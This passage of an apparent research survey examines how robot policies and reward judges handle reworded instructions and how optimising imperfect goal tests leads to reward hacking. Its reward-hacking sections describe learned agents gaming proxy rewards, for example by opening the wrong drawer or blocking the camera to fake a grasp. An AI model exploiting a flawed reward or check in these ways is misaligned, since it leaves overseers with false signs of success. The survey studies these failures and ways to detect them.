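A policy that ignores the words will get a perfect score for consistency under paraphrase. *CoBoVLA* (Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal, 2026) points to an extreme case, a network with just half a million parameters that scores 95.8% on LIBERO using a lookup table of 40 task numbers in place of language.

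OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well on the Object suite without an instruction as with one, but it lost a third of its success rate on LIBERO-Para. These results are compatible if the model relies on the picture whenever the picture shows what the task is. In the Object suite, it can probably recognise the task from the arrangement of the groceries. In the Goal suite, it has to use the instruction, and it has learned only ten instructions.

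Fei and colleagues go further and describe VLAs as "largely insensitive to language variations". Their own results are more mixed, because rewording lowered their ten models' scores by 25 points on average and the original OpenVLA's score from 76.5% to 26.8%.

### Verdicts that depend on the wording

Judges have the same two faults. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) pairs 2,390 recordings of real robots with 21,673 verified paraphrases of their instructions, about nine per recording. Only the wording changes for a given recording, so a good judge should always give it the same score.

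Rewording alone often changed the score substantially, and the rating of some recordings changed from failure to success. Paraphrases that differed more from the original had larger effects. Neither larger models nor models that reasoned before answering were reliably more consistent. Reward models trained on robot recordings were much more consistent than general VLMs.

Suppose a robot stops once its judge gives a probability above 0.8 that the dishes are loaded. If "load the dishwasher" gets 0.83 and "put the dishes in the dishwasher" gets 0.76 for the same view of the rack, the robot stops after the first request and keeps rearranging plates after the second. In training, a policy given both wordings would be rewarded for the same behaviour under the first but not the second.

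A judge's verdicts can also stay the same under rewording because they don't depend on the evidence. *GridWM-Judge*, a benchmark that tests 13 VLMs as judges in simple grid worlds, finds that the weaker models give nearly the same verdict whatever happens. The stronger models do track events, but their verdicts also shift with changes that shouldn't matter.

The same doubt applies to the trained reward models. Liang and colleagues found that some specialised judges made little use of the instruction. Such a judge would seem very steady when the instruction was paraphrased. To rule this out, researchers would have to check that the steady judges also change their scores when the instruction asks for something else.

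### Training on more phrasings

The most direct remedy, training the policy on many phrasings of each instruction, has had uneven results. The version of π0 that Watts and Cui tested had already been trained this way. They estimate that this training improved success on naturally worded requests by 20% relative to a version without it, but a single edit could still change the result by up to 61 points.

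Arora and colleagues fine-tuned SmolVLA on 27,222 paraphrases written by a language model. Its success rate rose from 8% to 36.5% on a sample of 200 LIBERO-Para instructions, but fell from 83% to 67% on the standard instructions. Arora and colleagues also cite a much better result by Hanlong Li and others, who removed nearly all of the loss from paraphrasing in OpenVLA. Li's group used LIBERO's Spatial suite and their own paraphrases, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

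Similar training can make a judge less sensitive to wording. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) trained reward models for text to give similar scores to paraphrases, which roughly halved the accuracy lost to rewording on one part of their test. The method would carry over easily to judges of video, but the gain may not be as large.

### Rewriting the instruction first

Watts and Cui leave the policy alone and change the sentence before the robot receives it. Their method has three steps:

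1. A vision-language model writes many phrasings of a set of training tasks. The simulator measures how often the robot succeeds with each one. For tasks they can't simulate, the researchers use a rougher score, based on how closely the robot's predicted gripper commands match those in an expert's recording.
2. A language model reads the 5,453 scored phrasings and writes 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" and never changing it to "dish".
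3. When a new instruction arrives, a language model rewrites it once according to the rules, and the robot acts on the rewritten version.

They tested the rules with π0 on 12 tasks that had not been used to develop them. Some of the instructions came from 37 people who watched a video of each task and wrote down how they would ask for it. The rules produced a relative increase in success of 16% to 27% over the original wording. Because the starting rates were only 23% to 26%, the gain was about 4 to 6 percentage points, and the robot still failed in roughly 70% of attempts.

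Part of the gain came from rewriting the instructions, even without the rules. On the human instructions, the rules improved success by 6% to 11% relative to a rewriter without them. They helped more on convoluted instructions, improving success by 23% to 29%.

With π0.5 on LIBERO, a new set of rules raised success from 93.6% to 97.8% on the fine-tuning tasks and had no effect on other tasks. Changing "hot plate" and similar words to "stove" added 45 points on the few instructions that contained them. Rewriting takes 4 to 20 seconds, depending on the language model, but happens only once per request.

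The rules can also erase a difference that the person intended. "Hot plate" should become "stove" in a scene with only a stove, but in a kitchen that has both, the same rule would make the agent turn on the wrong appliance.

A related option is to have a language model write a program for the robot, so that the words never reach a network that controls movement. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026) built such a system, which lets people correct the program in ordinary language. They varied the phrasing between attempts on a real arm and observed that π0 and π0.5 were inconsistent across phrasings while their own system was not. They don't report success rates by phrasing, so this is only suggestive, but there is little other evidence from physical robots.

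### Codes between the words and the movements

CoBoVLA, the model that Arora and colleagues built, puts a narrow channel between language and movement:

1. A small text network turns each step of the instruction into six codes, each chosen from a list of 32. It learns from paraphrases to give the same codes to sentences with the same meaning.
2. A planner receives the codes and the camera images, and chooses a series of short motions, such as approaching, closing the gripper and lifting.
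3. A third network turns those motions into motor commands.

Only the text network receives the words. If "turn on the stove" and "fire up the cooktop" produce the same codes, the rest of the system can't treat them differently. Developers can improve the text network with more sentences, without recording more robot demonstrations.

CoBoVLA succeeded on 91.4% of the standard attempts and 81.1% of LIBERO-Para, more than any model in the table above except UnifoLM-VLA-0. The codes also show where the loss occurs. The text network produced the right codes for 84.5% of the paraphrases, and the robot then succeeded 91.0% of the time. With the wrong codes, it succeeded 27.2% of the time. Together these give

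0.845 × 0.910 + 0.155 × 0.272 ≈ 0.811,

which is the overall success rate. Nearly all of the 10-point loss from paraphrasing therefore comes from the text network.

When this system misinterprets a request, it tends to carry out the wrong task competently. In 181 attempts, the codes were those of a different task, and the robot completed that task in 175 of them. For instance, the network selected the codes for putting the bowl on the plate in 32 of 34 paraphrases of "put the bowl on top of the cabinet" that replaced "cabinet" with "sideboard". The mistake is visible in the codes before the robot moves, whereas VLAs like π0.5 allow such a check only if they write out their next step. But someone has to know which codes to expect. Researchers know this in a benchmark, and in a kitchen the robot could perhaps translate the codes back into a standard sentence and ask for confirmation.

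The test was also favourable, because LIBERO-Para has only ten underlying instructions and the text network trained on paraphrases of all ten, though not on the exact sentences in the test. Arora and colleagues point out that it might work just as well to find the closest of the ten instructions and pass it to a strong existing policy, but they haven't tried this.

None of these remedies helps when a person says "washing machine" but means "dishwasher". A better text network would give that request the codes for the washing machine, so the robot would load the wrong appliance more reliably. Nor do the remedies help when a request leaves out the soap or could refer to more than one cup. In all these cases, the robot needs other evidence of what the person wants, or it has to ask.

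### A test for understanding

A robot that ignores the instruction scores well on paraphrase tests, and one that has memorised a few sentences can score well on tests that change the goal. A better test would change both the wording and the goal in the same scene. Suppose a plate and a cup are on the counter, and a robot has learned to load each of them. The table shows which object each of three policies would load.

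| Instruction | Ignores the words | Has memorised the wording | Understands the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the plate in the dishwasher" (familiar) | Plate | Plate | Plate |
| "The flat dish goes in the dishwasher" (new) | Plate | Unpredictable | Plate |
| "Put the cup in the dishwasher" (familiar) | Plate | Cup | Cup |
| "The mug goes in the dishwasher" (new) | Plate | Unpredictable | Cup |

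Researchers should give the robot credit for a scene only if it chooses the right object in all four runs. A policy that ignores the words is right in half of the runs but never in all four runs of a scene. A policy that picks an object at random gets all four right in 1 of 16 scenes on average.

The new words, such as "mug", must not appear in the robot's training instructions. The researchers should swap the positions of the plate and the cup between scenes so that the robot can't rely on location. They should also record which object it reaches for, because a robot that drops the right cup has still interpreted the request correctly. Finally, they should include a meaningless instruction such as "xxx", which should make the robot stop or ask for clarification.

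The same four sentences can test a judge. Given a video of a robot loading the plate, the judge should pass the attempt under both plate sentences and fail it under both cup sentences.

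## What happens when an agent optimises an imperfect goal test

A goal test that is right 95% of the time may be good enough for checking one attempt. It can be much less reliable for training an agent, because training makes whatever the test accepts more common, including failures it wrongly accepts.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 5% of its attempts to load a dishwasher, and its judge accepts 95% of the successes and 5% of the failures. In 1,000 attempts there are 50 successes and 950 failures, and the judge accepts an average of 47.5 of each, so half of the accepted attempts are failures. If the robot then learns to imitate the accepted attempts, training reinforces the failures as well as the successes.

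The outcome depends on which failures the judge accepts. One judge might accept failures at random, while another might always accept one kind, such as a plate in the wrong rack, and reject every other kind. If plates in the wrong rack make up 5% of failures, the two judges start with the same error rates. The table assumes that after each round the robot reproduces exactly the mix of attempts that the judge accepted.

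| Round | Successes if the errors are random | Successes if the judge always accepts the wrong rack |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 95% | 49% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 47% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 39% |

The judge with random errors accepts 95% of successes and 5% of failures, so each round multiplies the odds of success by 95/5 = 19 and the failures soon disappear. The other judge accepts every attempt that puts a plate in the wrong rack but only 95% of successes, so the wrong-rack attempts gradually come to outnumber the successes.

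*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses language-model training in which the judge makes random errors. The outcome depends on J, the share of successes that the judge accepts minus the share of failures that it accepts. If J is positive, failures die out and the errors only slow the learning. If J is negative, failures take over. Here J is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 across all failures, which is very good. But if we count only the failures where plates are in the wrong rack, all of which the judge accepts, J is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05.

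Experiments with random errors can therefore look reassuring. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a language model to write Python programs while reversing some of the test results. Reversing all the results for a randomly chosen 20% of the groups of attempts lowered the final score by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two. They ran each setting only a few times, so the true losses could be somewhat larger. They also drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the model had no consistent mistake to exploit. They note that their experiments don't cover persistent blind spots.

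Accepting failures usually does more harm than rejecting successes. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) changed rewards at random and found that performance fell sharply as false acceptances increased, while false rejections did much less damage. In the dishwasher example, accepting one more percentage point of the failures adds 9.5 bad attempts per 1,000 to the accepted set, while rejecting one more point of the successes removes 0.5 good attempts. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reports a similar result for rewards from vision-language models. When a simulated judge ignored the order of the instructions, its false rewards trapped the agent in a cycle of useless actions.

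### Proxy reward and true reward

The reward an agent trains on is a proxy for what its designers want. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the proxy gap as

Δ = r* − r̃,

where r* is the true reward for some behaviour and r̃ is the proxy reward. A constant gap is harmless. If a judge gives every attempt 0.2 too much, the same attempts still come out on top. The trouble starts when the judge overrates some behaviour more than the rest, because optimisation then favours that behaviour.

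Optimising an imperfect goal test is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Early in training, attempts with a high proxy reward tend to be good ones, but later the agent finds unusual behaviour that the reward model's training hardly covered. In one case, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera, and the reward model scored this as a grasp.

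Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

An agent that switches from π to π′ improves its score and makes things worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic (worth 1) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (worth 2). A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom never ranks a worse outcome above a better one, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. But if the robot can also act at random, this proxy is hackable too. Cleaning only the attic, one time in ten, earns a proxy reward of 0.1,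 while always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0, although it is worth ten times as much to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies, including those that act at random, the only proxy rewards that can't be hacked are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and trivial ones that rank all policies equally. They concede that this definition of hacking is arguably too strict, because a proxy counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite orders, even if no training process would ever find those policies. For example, they note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. A hackable proxy may therefore work well in practice.

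*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict definition. It starts from a reference policy, such as typical human driving, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on that policy's behaviour. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This fits the practical question of whether optimisation left people worse off. A designer can sometimes meet this standard, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method of correcting a proxy meets it.

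### Goals that leave something out

The dishwasher goal doesn't mention keeping the china in one piece. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied what such omissions cost. They prove that a proxy that leaves out even one thing a person cares about will eventually push the person's total below any given level, under these assumptions:

- The person always wants more of every quantity.
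- The quantities compete for limited resources, so beyond some point the robot can raise one only by lowering another.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad for the person.
- At least one omitted quantity can fall far enough.
- The proxy never changes, and the robot raises it as far as it will go.

Let x be how clean the dishes are and y be how intact they stay. Hotter water and a stronger spray increase x but reduce y by wearing out the china, so the machine is limited to x² + y² ≤ 100, with x and y at least zero. The person values both equally, so the true value is x + y, but the robot's reward is x alone.

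| Cleanliness (the robot's reward) | Condition of the china | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| 9.8 | 2.0 | 11.8 |
| 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

At first the robot's work helps, because it makes the room cleaner with little damage to the china. After the third row it does harm, and the last 0.2 gain in cleanliness lowers the china's condition by 2.0. The reward rises all the way down the table, so it never gives the robot a reason to stop. The loss in this example is limited because the china's condition can't fall below zero. The theorem's loss is unlimited only if an omitted quantity can keep falling.

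The theorem doesn't cover every incomplete goal, because it assumes that more of a rewarded quantity is always better. When the goal is a true-or-false test, a robot gains nothing from further scrubbing once the test has passed. Such a goal is safer in this respect, although the robot may still chip a plate while meeting it. This protection disappears if the robot also earns reward for speed, or for raising a judge's confidence from 0.97 to 0.99.

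Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to avoid this problem. The robot could leave everything the goal doesn't mention unchanged, but this is hard when nobody has a list of those things. Or the person could revise the goal regularly, rewarding whatever matters most at that moment. In the example, the person would ask for cleanliness at the start and stop the robot around the third row. This works only if the robot wastes nothing and doesn't change things faster than the person can respond.

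### The wrong drawer

The same problem occurs with robots. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. A fixed judge gave the reward based on images of each attempt, while the simulator separately recorded which drawer had moved. For comparison, the study also trained the same starting policy on the simulator's measure of task success. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, and in another 14.1% it failed and pulled the upper drawer further open.

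| Source of reward | Change in successes (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training with Robometer raised the success rate, but whether it improved the robot's behaviour overall depends on how much harm opening the wrong drawer does. If opening the wrong drawer is as bad as opening the right one is good, and other failures are neutral, the robot ended up slightly worse than it started.

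The effect also appeared on a real arm. In 120 trials per condition, the starting policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time. The rate was 24.2% after simulated training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the simulator's signal.

Robometer's overall accuracy didn't reveal the problem either. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above an attempt that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The overall figure was high because most failures barely moved any drawer and were easy to recognise. When the instruction named the upper drawer instead, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

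Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. Many training methods maximise

average reward − β × KL,

where KL measures how far the policy's behaviour has moved from where it started, and a larger β means milder optimisation. The best policy then produces each attempt τ with a probability proportional to

π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β),

where π₀ is the starting policy and r is the reward. Under mild optimisation, a type of attempt becomes more common if its average reward is above the average of the attempts it competes with. It doesn't have to score higher than success.

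At the start, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures. The average for all attempts was 0.32, so the other failures averaged about 0.18. If every attempt of each type scored exactly its type's average, the formula would give 30% successes and 23% wrong-drawer failures at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1, which is much stronger optimisation, it would give 61% and 37%. Both shares grow as attempts that did little become rarer.

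Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the averages. In a separate experiment, the policy generated its movements from random noise, and training could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences. One training method settled on the sequences that Robometer scored highest. Wrong-drawer failures became dominant, and successes fell.

Luo and colleagues also tested the explanation on another task, in which the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a block while ignoring a similar cube next to it. Before training, they correctly predicted that wrong stacks would increase in one of three arrangements. The rate of wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

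### Robots that look successful

A person can easily see when an agent has opened the wrong drawer, but other failures are less obvious. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, found that reward models also overrate attempts that look right but are careless or unsafe. They compared three models' rankings of real robots' attempts at the same task with human rankings. When the task was picking up and placing objects, the models ordered 72% to 77% of the pairs as people did. On tool-use tasks, the figure was only 52% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%.

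In one of Tian and colleagues' videos, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but the scores from all three models kept rising. In another, a robot spilled nuts beside a plate while the scores from two of the models still indicated progress. Training a policy on such scores would not teach it to avoid hitting the bowl or spilling the nuts. Tian and colleagues showed that the rewards were wrong, but they didn't train a policy on them, so they didn't measure how much worse a robot would become as a result.

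They blame the shortage of recorded failures. To test this, they gave examples of bad behaviour to one method, which uses GPT-5 to score videos. Describing the behaviour in words made little difference. Adding videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding scores for each moment of a failed attempt improved it by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the benefit for an unfamiliar task may be smaller.

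### Finding the fault before training

How easily a person can find a fault in advance depends on what the goal has become.

| Form of the goal | Typical fault | What optimisation does with it | Can inspection catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical condition | A condition is missing | The planner takes the cheapest route, such as skipping the soap | Often, because the list is short, but a reader has to notice what isn't there |
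| Program | A weight is too large, or a check has a loophole | The policy collects reward beside the rack | Partly; people can read the code and build scenes that should fail it |
| Judge's opinion | The judge overrates one kind of failure | That failure becomes more common | Not by reading; someone has to test the judge on the policy's own attempts |
| Inferred aim | The true goal isn't among the candidates, or the model of the person is wrong | The agent pursues the wrong aim with growing confidence | Partly; people can read the candidates and assumptions, but can't list every missing goal |

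The effect of optimisation also depends on the form of the goal test. A planner can exploit a missing condition the first time it runs, because it searches for the easiest plan that passes. A policy trained on a program or a judge usually needs many attempts to find a loophole. An agent that infers its aim can guard against mistakes by staying uncertain about that aim. In inverse reward design, for example, the robot avoids terrain that its designer's reward didn't cover.

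For judges, Luo and colleagues propose a check before training:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test situations.
2. Have people, or the simulator, label each attempt as a success, an action on the wrong object, or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the judge.
4. Reject the judge if wrong-object attempts score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

The check needed between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. It gave the right answer in all nine studies, although two of the predictions were made after training. But it can find only the kinds of failure that the starting policy already produces and that someone thought to label, so it can miss new behaviour that training creates.

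A judge's average accuracy is a weaker guide. Lee and colleagues trained simulated robots with judges of varying quality and found a correlation of 0.83 between a judge's accuracy and the robot's later performance, which is good evidence that better judges help. This is consistent with *CriticHack*, because Robometer also raised the success rate, and a plot of success rates would not have shown the wrong drawers.

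### Remedies and their limits

Milder optimisation, through raising β or stopping early, keeps the policy closer to its starting behaviour, which limits both the damage and the improvement. In the drawer experiments, wrong-drawer failures increased at every checkpoint as the policy moved away from its starting point, so gentler training only delayed them. It helps more in cases like the china, where optimisation helps at first and then does harm, provided someone can tell when to stop.

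A higher threshold, such as the one Guo and colleagues used, makes the judge stricter, but it can help much less when the robot rarely succeeds. If their judge's error rates stayed the same but the robot succeeded only 5% of the time, 82% of the attempts the judge accepted would be failures.

Agreement among several judges, or among repeated readings of one image, helps only if their mistakes differ. Robometer and RoboReward both rewarded the wrong drawer, so a vote between them probably wouldn't have helped, but a sensor on the drawer could have.

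A judge can learn from the failures it wrongly accepted. Luo and colleagues recommend training judges on attempts in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object. New failures have to be collected after the judge is corrected, because a policy trained against the corrected judge may exploit another weakness. Tian and colleagues consider having judges report their uncertainty instead, but say that false acceptances are very hard to calibrate without examples of failure.

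People can review a sample of the attempts in a long training run, even if they can't watch them all. If a tenth of the attempts the goal test accepted were failures, a reviewer who checked 20 of them at random would have an 88% chance of finding at least one failure. Reviewers should record which object the robot used and what else it disturbed, as well as whether the attempt looked successful. They can still miss what the camera doesn't show.

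In simulation, designers can sometimes remove the false reward. After each attempt, Luo and colleagues put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place and rendered new images for Robometer to score. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer then looked as if nothing had happened. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on the simulator's own signal. Giving no reward when another object moved didn't work, because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers. Putting objects back would be wrong for any task in which the robot has to move something the instruction doesn't mention, such as a chair in front of the cabinet.

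### Choosing among finished attempts

Liang and colleagues think the best current judges are already good enough to choose among finished attempts. Choosing an attempt once doesn't give the robot a chance to learn what the judge overrates.

This is a good argument for limited selection, but selection is also a form of optimisation. Suppose a judge gives successes and wrong-drawer failures the same score, and scores all other attempts lower. If it chose from a large number of attempts by the starting policy in *CriticHack*, its choice would be a success 55% of the time, up from 17%, but a wrong drawer 45% of the time, triple the original share. If the judge scored wrong drawers slightly higher than successes, a larger pool would make the choice worse.

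The risk of selecting attempts with a judge also depends on how the selected attempts are used. A person who picks one video to show a colleague can check it first. On a real robot, selecting a finished attempt can't change what the robot already did, so people mostly select attempts to use as training data. When this was done over repeated rounds, as in the first table, a persistent error slowly took over even though the judge only accepted or rejected finished attempts. Selection with current judges is therefore reasonably safe when it happens once and a person checks the result, but less safe when it feeds repeated rounds of training.

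### Measuring how much accuracy is enough

Nobody has yet measured how accurate a goal test must be for a given amount of optimisation. Researchers could do so in a simulator that records the true outcome of every attempt, by varying three things separately:

- **The error rate.** They would build goal tests that accept 0%, 1%, 5% or 20% of failures.
- **The pattern of errors.** At each rate, one version would accept failures at random, and another would always accept the same kind, such as the wrong drawer.
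- **The amount of optimisation.** They would choose the best of 4, 16 or 64 attempts, run one round of imitation, and then do full training with several values of β.

Plesner and colleagues' experiment varies the first of these and compares several patterns of random error, so it could serve as a template. The new version would need errors that persist throughout training. It should also start from both weak and strong policies, because when a robot rarely succeeds, a much larger share of the attempts that the same judge accepts are failures.

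For each combination, the researchers would record true successes, each kind of failure, damage to other objects, and how far the policy had moved from its starting behaviour. They could then find the highest error rate at which more optimisation still improves the true result. If wrong-drawer failures become more common with optimisation even at an error rate of 1%, a designer would have to stop the judge from accepting them before training, however high its average accuracy. Finally, the researchers would repeat a few combinations with a real judge and a real robot, where nobody controls which failures the judge accepts.
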